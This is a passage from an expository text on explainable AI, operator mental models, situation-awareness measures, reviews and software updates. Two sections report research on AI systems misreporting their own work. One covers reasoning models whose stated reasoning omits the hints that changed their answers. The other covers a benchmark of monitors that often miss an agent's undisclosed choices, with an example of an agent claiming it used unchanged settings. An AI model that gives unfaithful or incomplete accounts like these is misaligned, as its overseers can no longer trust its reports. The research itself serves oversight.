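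Finally, he plays a recording of a different foggy mission she has not seen and stops it shortly before the drone reports. He asks what it will report and what she would have done by then. If she says it will warn her, she has not absorbed the correction, even though she wrote the rule a few minutes earlier, and they return to the explanation. If she says it may well report "no target found" and that she would already be flying the drone manually, he files the rule with the briefing for her next mission. She adds a new prediction to it, and they start the next review by reading that prediction aloud.

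## Whether the lesson lasts: measuring situation awareness in later missions

Minutes after the explanation, the drone operator in the fog example could predict what the drone would report. But her next foggy mission may be weeks away. By then she may have forgotten the correction, or may remember it but fail to connect it with the grey picture on her screen.

To find out whether the lesson lasts, researchers have to measure what the operator believes about the drone, what she knows about the situation during the later mission, and whether she takes over at the right moments. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesize that a good explanation leads to a good mental model, which in turn leads to good performance. The lesson can be lost at any point between explanation and performance, and a single score at the end would not show where.

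### Measuring the mental model

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people predict, say or draw. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods of doing this. Three of them suit operators particularly well.

In a prediction task, the researcher stops a recording and asks the operator what the system will do next, how confident she is, and why she made that prediction. The confidence rating distinguishes a false belief from a gap in knowledge. An operator who is certain that the drone will warn her about fog has no reason to check, while one who is only guessing might. The operator's reasons matter because a correct prediction can rest on a wrong belief. She may predict "no target found" because she thinks the river is empty, not because she knows that the drone can't see through the fog.

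The researcher can also ask the operator to state the system's limits. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking people whether they can imagine circumstances in which the system might make errors or bad decisions. The researcher can then check the answer against the developers' test results. Ticking limits on a printed list would be easier, but the operator has to recall them without a list during a mission.

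The third method is to have the operator draw how the system works. Hoffman and colleagues break an expert's account of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations between them and six statements. One statement, for example, is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. If a person's drawing contains three of the six statements, their model is scored as 50 percent complete. This score gives every statement equal weight, although the statements are rarely equally important. An officer of the Royal Majesty could have drawn nearly the whole navigation system correctly and left out only the fact that dead reckoning disabled the position alarm.

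These methods can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which better diagrams did not go with better predictions. They also cite 1988 work by Berry and Broadbent showing that people can run a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or wrongly. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method. If only one is possible, prediction seems the best choice for operators, because it is closest to what they have to do.

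Comparing results across studies is even harder. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues point out in their proposal for a 2027 workshop, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, that interviews, prediction tests and drawings each rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is. A study that finds explanations improved people's drawings and another that finds no change in their predictions can therefore both be correct.

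Asking people how satisfied they are with an explanation is no substitute for testing their understanding. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, and they can feel satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong. Having to put their understanding into words can correct this, so a thorough test of someone's mental model may improve it as well as measure it.

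### Measuring awareness during a mission

In 1988, Endsley proposed the best-known measure of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher freezes a simulated mission at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays, and asks questions about the situation. The correct answers come from the simulator's data. An operator might have to state the drone's battery level (level 1), say whether that is enough for the current plan (level 2), and predict where the drone will be in five minutes (level 3).

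The main advantage is that the questions can measure each level of situation awareness separately, and can distinguish awareness of the machine from awareness of everything else. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) used such questions in an experiment with 30 people and a four-legged robot. The robot explored a cluttered room, and participants followed it to the places it had found, guided either by a mobile phone or by augmented-reality glasses that drew the robot's position and path onto the room. Both devices showed the same information. The researchers stopped the task at three points to ask about the robot and about hazards such as a remote-control car, an overhead obstacle and a person walking by.

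With the glasses, people were better at perceiving the robot's state, but no better at understanding or predicting what it would do, and no more aware of the room. The eye-tracking data suggest that people no longer had to look at a map, but looked at the graphics instead of their surroundings. An experimenter who had asked only where the robot was would have concluded that the glasses improved situation awareness.

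SAGAT has drawbacks. It needs a simulator or a task that can stop safely, and the operator has to answer from memory. An operator who knows where to find the battery level may not bother to remember it, and SAGAT counts this as ignorance. The questions can also draw her attention to something she had missed.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while they work, without freezing the task or blanking the displays. Because operators can look up the answers, researchers measure response time as well as accuracy. An operator who knows the situation, or knows where to look, answers quickly. The researcher first asks whether the operator is ready and starts timing when she says yes, so that a busy moment does not count as poor awareness. But the questions still add to the operator's work, and she may neglect the mission to answer them.

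Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared how well the two methods detect differences in awareness and predict performance, and examined their methodological problems. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, cite this work as showing that SAGAT does better than other measures on sensitivity, intrusiveness and bias. Endsley developed SAGAT, so independent assessments matter. A recent one, *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), draws on 14 systematic reviews covering more than 470 studies. It lists 38 measures, most with little supporting evidence, and finds the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, along with concerns about how practical it is to use.

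The cheapest approach is to ask operators to rate their own awareness. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Salmon and colleagues, in *Situation awareness measurement*, trace to 1990 work by Taylor, asks for ratings of three things: how well the person understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of her attention (D), and how much attention she had to give (S). The score is

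U − (D − S)

Each rating is on a scale from 1 to 7, so scores run from −5 to 13. On the evening of the grounding, the second officer of the Royal Majesty might have rated his understanding at 6, the demand at 2 and his available attention at 5. Those ratings would give a score of 9, well towards the top of the scale, even though his ship was about 17 miles from where he thought it was.

Operators can't report gaps in their awareness that they haven't noticed. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, examines this difference between what operators know and what they think they know. Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside an objective measure. An operator who has a low SAGAT score but rates her awareness highly is in more danger than one who knows her awareness is poor, because only the second is likely to ask for help.

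### Judging an explanation by the awareness it supports

Sanneman and Shah apply these measures to explanations, which they sort into three levels that follow Endsley's. The first covers what a system did or is doing. The second covers why, including what the action means for the system's goals. The third covers what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar situation, and what would have to change for it to act differently.

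Chen's transparency model has similar levels but starts from the information a system can provide, whereas Sanneman and Shah start from the person's job. A designer lists the operator's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, then the information each decision requires at all three levels. The same list supplies the questions for a SAGAT-style test. An explanation has failed if the people who received it cannot answer those questions, even if they liked it.

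Their example is a rover searching another planet for water. An engineer looks after the rover's health and a scientist looks after its experiments, so they need different explanations. While the rover drives between two sites, the researcher freezes the simulation and asks the engineer what the battery level is, how much power the rover needs to reach the next site, and whether it will have enough to get there and do the experiment. A skilled engineer could work out the third answer from the first two, but perhaps not in the time available.

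Sanneman and Shah proposed this method without reporting an experiment that used it. It measures only awareness of the AI system, so the engineer could answer all three questions correctly and still miss a dust storm. While a live display can tell an operator what the system will do next, the method suggests that a review should teach her what it would do in a similar situation. The fair test of that is to put her in such a situation some time later, without the explanation.

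### What drivers remember about cruise control

Adaptive cruise control is a good system for studying what people retain. It holds a set speed and slows down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to intervene in situations its sensors cannot handle. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, reports two studies that followed drivers over repeated use.

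In the first, 51 people drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks. Everyone used the same cruise control, but each group of 17 had read a different description of it. One description was correct, one left out problems the drivers would meet, and one added problems that never occurred.

Beggiato measured the drivers' mental models with a questionnaire and their awareness with a visual side task. The drivers did the task throughout, and he recorded how often they completed it. A driver who expects trouble should leave the task alone for a while, so a drop in its rate at the right place suggests that the driver saw the trouble coming. The method indicates anticipation more than perception or understanding, but it requires no questions, so it doesn't interrupt the drive or give the driver hints.

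Correctly informed drivers cut back on the side task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers given the flattering description did so only after they had encountered the problem once. Experience over the three drives moved their mental models towards those of the correctly informed group, but it also steadily lowered their trust in the system, which did not recover. Trust rose among drivers who had known about the same failures beforehand.

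The drivers who had read about problems that never occurred gradually dropped those problems from their mental models. Their awareness, as Beggiato measured it, had already declined by the second drive. They were arguably right to forget, because the description they had read was false and each drive without those problems was evidence against it.

That defence does not apply to the second study, which took place on real roads and involved the real limits of a production car. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Most of their learning happened the first time they used the system, and it levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours at the wheel. The curve followed the power law of learning, under which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement.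 Trust and acceptance followed a similar curve and did not decline. But the limits that drivers had read about and never encountered tended to fade from their mental models.

These drivers grew more comfortable with the system while forgetting part of what they knew about its error boundary. The study was small, with fifteen people on one route, and it did not test how they would handle a limit they had forgotten. Still, the two studies together suggest that explanations are most useful for rare failures. Experience teaches operators about common failures and keeps that knowledge fresh, though they lose some trust in the process. They tend to forget rare failures, which they can hardly learn about from experience. Beggiato recommends reminding drivers of a system's limits periodically. The equivalent in a review would be to spend less time on failures that operators meet every week and more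 on those they haven't seen for months.

Longer experience does not close the gap. The AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models of ADAS Technology* followed new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control for six months. Their knowledge of the system improved somewhat. They ended up between two benchmark groups from an earlier study, one with strong mental models and one with weak ones, in both their driving and the accuracy of their mental models. The groups may have differed in other ways because the comparison is across studies, but six months of ownership evidently was not as effective as good instruction.

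Some evidence also suggests that the mental model matters when the system fails. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied 26 people, some of whom already used such a system. The users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, while their trust in it had no detectable effect. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. The effect it did find suggests that a researcher who can measure only one of the two should measure mental models.

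Remembering a system's limit does not guarantee that a driver will use that knowledge on the road. *From Concept to Action* (2024) distinguishes a driver's general mental model from the applied model that the current situation activates, and notes that the two may not match. A driver may remember that her car loses the lane markings in low sun and still not think of it when she turns west at six in the evening. She would score full marks on a questionnaire, and only a test during the drive could reveal the problem.

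### A trial of the whole chain

None of these driving studies tests Miller's prediction that debriefing people after one mission improves their awareness in later ones. Beggiato's drivers read a description before they set off, but nobody reviewed the car's decisions with them afterwards. Gu and colleagues' proposed Minecraft experiment would come closer, because people would use the review tool between houses. A direct test would need a review, a delay and then a situation the review had not covered.

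The drone in the fog can serve as the example again. Participants supervise a simulated drone that treats "can't see" as "nothing there", and the researchers assign them at random to one of two groups. The trial then has four parts:

1. **First missions.** Everyone has the same training and supervises the same three missions. In one of them, fog hides a barge and the drone reports "no target found".
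2. **Review.** Both groups spend half an hour on the same recordings and the four after-action review questions. In one group, the reviewer explains that the drone does not measure visibility. In the other, he asks the same questions but gives no reasons, and uses the spare minutes to replay the recording.
3. **A week's gap.** Nobody receives a reminder.
4. **New missions.** Participants first supervise several uneventful flights. Then they meet smoke over a forest, which defeats the drone for the same reason as the fog, and heavy rain, which looks bad on the screen but which this drone can handle.

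Both groups get a review because otherwise any difference between them could come from the extra half hour one group spent thinking about the mission. A week away from the drone tests whether people forget with time. The study also needs the uneventful flights because Beggiato's drivers lost their knowledge of the system's limits while they were using it and nothing went wrong.

Researchers use smoke to test whether operators learned the cause of the failure or only that it happens in fog. They use rain, in which the system does not fail, to identify operators who learned too broad a rule. An operator who takes over whenever the picture looks poor will do well in smoke, so researchers who tested only failures would mistake her caution for understanding.

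In some of the new missions, the researchers freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. They might ask how far the camera can see (level 1), whether the drone could detect a vehicle in the current conditions (level 2), and what it will report at the end of the search (level 3). Other missions run without a break, and the researchers record takeovers. Using both measures in one mission would be a mistake, because a question about visibility would draw the operator's attention to it and could affect later takeovers.

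A simple score for takeovers is the share of failures in which a person took over, minus the share of successes in which they took over needlessly. Someone who takes over in six of eight failures and two of eight successes scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Always taking over and never taking over both score zero. The trial has to measure takeovers separately from awareness because the two are only loosely related. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive correlation between awareness and task performance.

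Taken together, the measures show where the lesson was lost:

| Beliefs about the drone | Answers when the mission freezes | Takeovers | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still wrong | Wrong about the drone | Too few | She rejected the explanation or forgot it |
| Correct | Unaware of the smoke | Too few | She did not look at the camera view |
| Correct | Aware of the smoke, but expects a warning | Too few | She did not apply what she knew |
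| Correct | Correct | Too late | She needed more practice or more time |
| "It fails when the picture looks bad" | Wrong about the rain | Too many | She learned too broad a rule |

The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, such as the share of correct answers to the level 2 and level 3 questions about the drone. With a dozen to pick from, one would probably look impressive by chance.

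How many people the trial needs depends on the size of the effect, d, measured in standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. For a medium effect of d = 0.5, the formula gives 63 people per group, and a small correction for estimating the spread of scores from the sample raises this to 64. For d = 0.67, the average benefit of debriefs in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis, the corrected figure is 36 per group.

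Planning for 36 people per group would be optimistic, because the effect of 0.67 is for holding a debrief. Both groups here hold one, so the trial measures only what the explanation adds. If that added effect is 0.3, each group needs about 175 people. Some participants will also not return after a week. If one in ten drops out, the researchers have to recruit 72 people per group to end up with 64.

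Researchers could probably recruit enough students to fill groups of that size, but probably not enough licensed drone operators. They would need fewer people if the drone had two unrelated weaknesses, such as trouble with smoke and with moving shadows. Each operator would hear an explanation of one weakness, chosen at random, and a week later the researchers would compare her awareness of the two. If people's scores on the two weaknesses are moderately correlated (0.5), about 34 people in all would be enough to detect an effect of d = 0.5, compared with 128 in the two-group design. But an operator who learns about one weakness may start looking for others, which would be good for safety but would shrink the difference the researchers are trying to measure.

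The timing of the mental-model test also matters, because taking the test may teach people something. The researchers could test a randomly chosen half of each group straight after the review, and everyone at the end. If the people tested early do better in the new missions, the test helped them, and reviewers could ask its questions routinely.

A clear difference between the groups would show that the explanation improved awareness, but not that it did so by correcting a belief. Half an hour with someone who talks knowledgeably about the drone might just make people more attentive to it. To test this, a third group could hear an equally long and accurate explanation of something irrelevant, such as how the drone manages its battery. If that group became just as good at anticipating failures in smoke, the content of the explanation would matter much less than Miller assumes.

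## How explanations and reviews can teach the wrong lesson

The operator in the fog example learned a true fact about the drone from her review, and a rule that fitted it. She could instead have left the same half-hour review more willing to accept whatever the drone reports, or convinced of a false explanation. She would have had trouble noticing, because people are usually about as confident in a wrong lesson as in a right one.

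### Accepting advice because it comes with a reason

In many experiments where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI alone was more accurate than the people, even when they had its help. Anything that made participants follow the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they didn't understand it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by making the AI as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI.

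On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words 88 percent. Explanations, even those written by a person, did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks.

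These averages combine two opposite effects. With the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was correct on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so accuracy on the other eight could drop by five times as much as it rose on the 42 without lowering the average. A drone or an autopilot is usually right far more often than that, which makes the harm even harder to see in overall results.

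The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5 percent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less. An operator who can judge the system's answer directly is better protected than one who has only its reasons to judge by.

The content of an explanation may have little effect on how much people trust a system. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a program that recommended meals with no explanation, a real one, or an empty one that had the form of a reason but contained no information. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, although a study this small could easily miss a difference. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial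 Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites several other studies in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. "The drone flew on because its planner ranked that option highest" is a similarly empty explanation. It would satisfy many people in a debriefing, but it doesn't help the operator predict what the drone will do on its next flight.

Bansal and colleagues also tested a remedy. When the AI's confidence was below a threshold, the display highlighted evidence both for and against its answer. People then agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. For the beer reviews, the threshold flagged seven of the AI's eight errors along with 18 correct answers, so someone who became suspicious still had to work out which of the 25 were wrong. The AI made the eighth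 error with high confidence, so the display showed no evidence against it.

Another remedy is to have people think for themselves before they see the AI's advice. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which people relied too much on the AI's confidence when they saw it by itself, but not when they saw it after making their own prediction. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that force independent thought, for example by asking for a decision before showing the advice. These designs reduced over-reliance among their 199 participants compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

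### First impressions

People also give too much weight to what they learn first about a system, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had 110 students check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules, using a program that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. The program recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others poorly, such as pineapples. All the students worked through the same list, but about half began with the four rules that showed the program at its best, and the rest began with the four that exposed its weaknesses.

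Students who saw the program's strengths first made more errors, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. They were no better at estimating its weaknesses, so seeing early failures made them more careful without teaching them where the program was likely to fail. The program's explanations did not remove either effect.

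Knowledge of the field can make it harder for people to trust a system after early errors. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), an earlier experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan, domain experts who saw early errors had low trust in the system from the start, and their trust stayed low. Experts who first saw the system perform well adjusted their trust as errors appeared, while novices overestimated its accuracy whichever they saw first. Licensed pilots and ships' officers are domain experts, so a few early errors by a new system could make them distrust it permanently.

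Newer evidence suggests that the order matters less than this. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box supposedly marked where an AI had found a face, and had six seconds to accept the box or move it. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 pictures, but the AI's errors came mostly in the first half, mostly in the second half, or evenly throughout. The clearest effect was on difficult pictures with misplaced boxes, where people's own placements overlapped with the AI's by 19 percent if they had seen the errors early and by 24 percent in both other groups. In the second experiment, participants believed that developers had updated the AI between two sessions, and its earlier accuracy had no effect on how much they agreed with it afterwards.

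Differences between the two tasks may explain the results. Pesenti and colleagues' participants checked every answer against a picture and could correct it. Nourani's students chose which videos to inspect and had to work out the program's abilities for themselves, which is closer to supervising a real system for months. A lasting first impression therefore seems more likely to form during ordinary use than in a review where everyone looks at the same recordings. This is a reason to review an operator's first few missions with a new system even if nothing went wrong.

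Nourani and colleagues recommend controlling what new users see during training. But users who see the system's strengths first may rely on it too much, and those who see its weaknesses first may take over when the system would have done better. Mixing the two evenly may not prevent over-reliance, since Pesenti's participants who saw an even mix accepted bad boxes as readily as those who saw the errors late.

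An early belief can also affect how people take in explanations. In *The impact of explainable artificial intelligence on users' information processing* (Bauer et al., 2023), property experts estimated the listing prices of real German apartments with help from an AI that showed how each feature contributed to its estimate. The explanations changed the experts' mental models, but confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, influenced those changes, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. The changes also affected judgements in related areas that the AI had not addressed. If a reviewer explains ten decisions and nine fit the operator's existing beliefs, the explanations may strengthen those beliefs and the tenth may make little impression.

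### Overrating one's own understanding

People tend to overrate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) tested this tendency with everyday devices such as zips and locks, and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. Explanations of an AI can produce the same illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues had 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers study how much each factor had contributed to individual predictions. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

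Explanations of single decisions leave people to work out the general pattern for themselves, and so do debriefings. An operator may learn from a debriefing why a drone turned back on Tuesday, but not what the drone would do in a different wind. She may not notice this gap because the explanation of Tuesday's flight is convincing.

At the end of Nourani's experiment, students predicted how the program would classify 12 images. They were right 60 percent of the time, whether or not they had seen explanations, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions. For an operator, gaining confidence without accuracy is worse than learning nothing, because she decides whether to check the system partly by how sure she is.

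The usual remedy is to have people explain the system or predict what it will do in an unfamiliar case. This takes a few minutes per belief, and many people find it uncomfortable. It also only exposes the gap in their understanding, so in a review it should come early enough to leave time for an explanation.

### Explanations that misrepresent the system

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. Readers can't judge this from the text alone, and an explanation's clarity or popularity is poor evidence that it is true. Gu and colleagues cite a robot-log project by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues (2024) in which a language model's explanations were clear but not always accurate. Gu and colleagues also describe a project in which people preferred a language model's explanations to ones that followed fixed rules.

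A reviewer can catch a misread log by opening the log, but that does not work when the system is a language model and its stated reasons are part of the log. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether such reasons mention what influenced the model's answer. They added hints about the answer to test questions and, where a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

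Both models are old, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. The method is still useful because it tests a stated reason by changing the input and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose a drone's flight report gives strong wind as the reason it turned back. A reviewer can rerun the mission in a simulator with calm air. If the drone still turns back, the wind was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. The test requires a simulator that matches the real system and someone with time to run it, so it makes sense only for explanations that will change what the operator does.

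### Choices that nobody mentioned

An account can also be accurate in every sentence but leave out the decision that mattered. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a software engineering benchmark for this problem in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* It tests whether language model monitors can spot choices by an AI agent that its user should have had the chance to check.

One part of the benchmark uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. In one, an agent cleaning up after a session put at risk saved data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor reads the record up to just before the objection and has to identify the choice the user objected to. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 1, and the eight monitors scored between 0.26 and 0.51 when they worked from the raw record. Sun and colleagues also tested a program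 that groups the record into linked steps, each with its source. It improved the scores of seven of the eight monitors, but the best score was still only 0.52.

Because each of those sessions contained a choice worth reporting, a monitor could not lose points for raising false alarms. The researchers therefore ran another test of three of the monitors on 50 sessions with such a choice and 50 without.

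| Monitor | Real cases flagged, raw record | Real cases flagged, grouped record | False alarms, raw record | False alarms, grouped record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly all the important hidden choices because it flagged nearly every session. GLM-5.3 with the grouped record was the best at distinguishing sessions that contained such a choice from those that didn't, but it would still be tiring to work with. If one session in ten contained an important hidden choice, GLM-5.3 would raise about 20 alarms per 100 sessions, around 14 of them false, and miss nearly half of the real cases.

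Longer records made the problem harder. With the raw record, the three monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 percent of the shortest sessions and 42 percent of the longest. In all the failures that the researchers traced in this part of the benchmark, the grouped record had given the monitor the relevant events, but the monitor did not recognise what they meant. In Endsley's terms, this resembles a failure of comprehension.

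The benchmark shows that an operator can't yet count on an automatic monitor to find what an agent's account omits. However, it tested programs rather than people, and it covered software work rather than vehicles. It also can't show how often agents leave out important choices, because the researchers selected sessions that contained one.

Sun and colleagues also ran an agent on five research tasks, once with a review tool and once without. In one task, the agent's usual way of running an experiment failed, so it switched to a fallback that assigned random numbers to the test problems differently. Without the review tool, the agent reported the fallback and said it had used the same settings, but did not mention the change in the random numbers, so its user would have believed the comparison was fair. With the tool, it found the change, corrected it and repeated the run. These single runs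 are only illustrations, but a vehicle could mislead its operator in the same way. A drone might climb to avoid fog, fly the rest of its route too high to see a barge, and report that it had covered the whole river.

A reviewer can guard against such omissions by comparing the request, the account and the log, as the more accurate participants did in Wu's study of finished office work. A half-hour debriefing is too short to check hours of log, but the reviewer can at least check the entries that support the lesson the operator is about to draw, and ask what the system changed after the original plan failed.

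### Knowing how the mission ended

Reviews can also mislead. Someone who knows how a mission ended tends to overestimate how predictable the outcome was (hindsight bias) and to judge the decision by its result (outcome bias).

In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in cases where a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed the harm from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

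When an operator reviews a machine's decisions, this bias distorts her sense of when the machine fails. A drone's decision to fly past a faint signal looks like a mistake if the signal was the missing barge and efficient if it was a log, although the decision was the same. Success can mislead her too. In the earlier hypothetical example, the drone completed 60 percent of its foggy missions, while its operator would have completed 80 percent. She was therefore more likely than not to see the drone succeed on any one foggy mission and conclude that she could leave it alone in fog. To judge that decision, she needs the success rate over many missions.

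Thinking through the alternatives reduces hindsight bias. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Among those who knew the correct one, fewer showed the bias if they had to give a reason why each of the three might have been right. The exercise did not eliminate the bias. Reviewers can apply this in a debriefing by asking what else the faint signal could have been, which takes a minute or two per decision.

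Hiding the outcome is a stronger measure. The reviewer can stop the recording at the point of decision and ask someone who does not know how the mission ended to judge the decision. This takes another person's time. The operator usually knows the outcome already, so her best protection is a prediction she wrote down before the mission.

### Agreeing too soon

An after-action review is supposed to end with one account of events that everyone accepts, but groups often settle on one too early because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this problem in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. In these experiments, each member has some facts that the others lack, and the group can find the right answer only by pooling them. These groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups in which everyone had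 all the facts.

Knowledge of an autonomous system is usually spread across several people. The engineer knows that the drone doesn't measure visibility, the operator knows what her screen showed, and the patrol boat's crew knows where the barge was. If the most senior person opens the review by blaming the camera, the others may look for evidence about the camera. A fluent explanation from a language model could have the same effect if everyone reads it first.

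Members of military teams already review a mission alone before they meet, so each person can form a separate account. Writing the account down makes it harder to abandon, and the leader can collect the notes and start with the points that only one person raised. This lengthens the preparation and the meeting, and the group may end up with two accounts and not enough evidence to choose between them. In that case, recording both is better than teaching the operator the more popular one.

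### Near misses and training with failures

A near miss is a failure that luck kept from doing harm, and people tend to treat it as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley found that people rated a space mission's manager about as highly when the mission had escaped failure by luck as when it had simply gone well. If people repeatedly treat near misses as successes, the fault comes to seem a normal part of the work. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Something similar may have happened on the Royal Majesty, where the crew had got used to harmless episodes of chopping.

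Reviewers can counter this by asking what would have happened with slightly worse luck, and treating the mission as a failure if the consequences would have been serious. That means more reviews, many of missions in which nobody was hurt, and operators may come to see them as a formality. The approach also depends on someone noticing the near miss.

Trainers can instead let operators experience failures in a simulator. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. A program diagnosed faults, and participants could look up the information needed to check each diagnosis. During training, half had seen the program give wrong diagnoses, while the others had only heard that it could. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses went on to check significantly more of the information. Participants still generally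 checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Bahner and colleagues concluded that such training is useful but may not be enough.

A warning without the experience had less effect on behaviour, which casts some doubt on the idea that a verbal explanation can correct a mental model. However, the warning was general, and the experiment did not test a specific explanation of when and why the program failed, which would have told people where to look.

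Training with failures uses simulator time, and the extra checking takes attention from other tasks. Nourani's results suggest that trainees who see a system fail early may also underrate what it does well. Trainers can reduce this risk by including conditions that look difficult but the system can handle, such as heavy rain for the drone in the fog example.

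## Keeping operators' mental models current when the system changes

An operator can learn the right lesson from a review, remember it for months and still make mistakes because the system has since changed. Developers retrain models, replace sensor software and adjust thresholds, often without changing anything on the operator's screen, which leaves her with a mental model of a version no longer in use.

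Knowing the old version well can make an operator more likely to miss failures after an update. If the system starts to fail in conditions where it used to be reliable, the new failures happen in situations she no longer checks. A newcomer who didn't yet trust the system would be more likely to catch them.

### Counting what an update breaks

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to users' expectations. A workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives a medical example. A doctor uses a program that predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its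 mistakes on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

The compatibility score measures how much of the old version's reliability an update preserves:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

Suppose a drone's old software is right on 80 of 100 cases and its new software is right on 90 of them, but the new software fails 8 that the old version got right. It still gets 72 of those 80 right, so its compatibility is 72/80, or 90 percent. It also fixes 18 of the 20 cases that the old software got wrong.

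We assume the operator knew exactly where the old software failed, took over in those 20 cases, and succeeds in 80 percent of the cases she handles herself.

| Software and operator | Software succeeds | Operator succeeds | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, operator knows its limits | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| New software, operator keeps her old habits | 72 | 16 | 88 |
| New software, operator never takes over | 90 | 0 | 90 |
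| New software, operator knows its new limits | 90 | 8 | 98 |

The updated software handles ten more cases correctly, but the operator and drone together handle eight fewer. Until the operator learns the software's new limits, she would do better to disregard what she learned about the old version and let the drone decide every case.

She would also have difficulty discovering the problem, because all eight new failures are among the 80 cases she leaves to the drone. In the 20 cases she still watches, the new software would be right in 18, which would look to her like a clear improvement.

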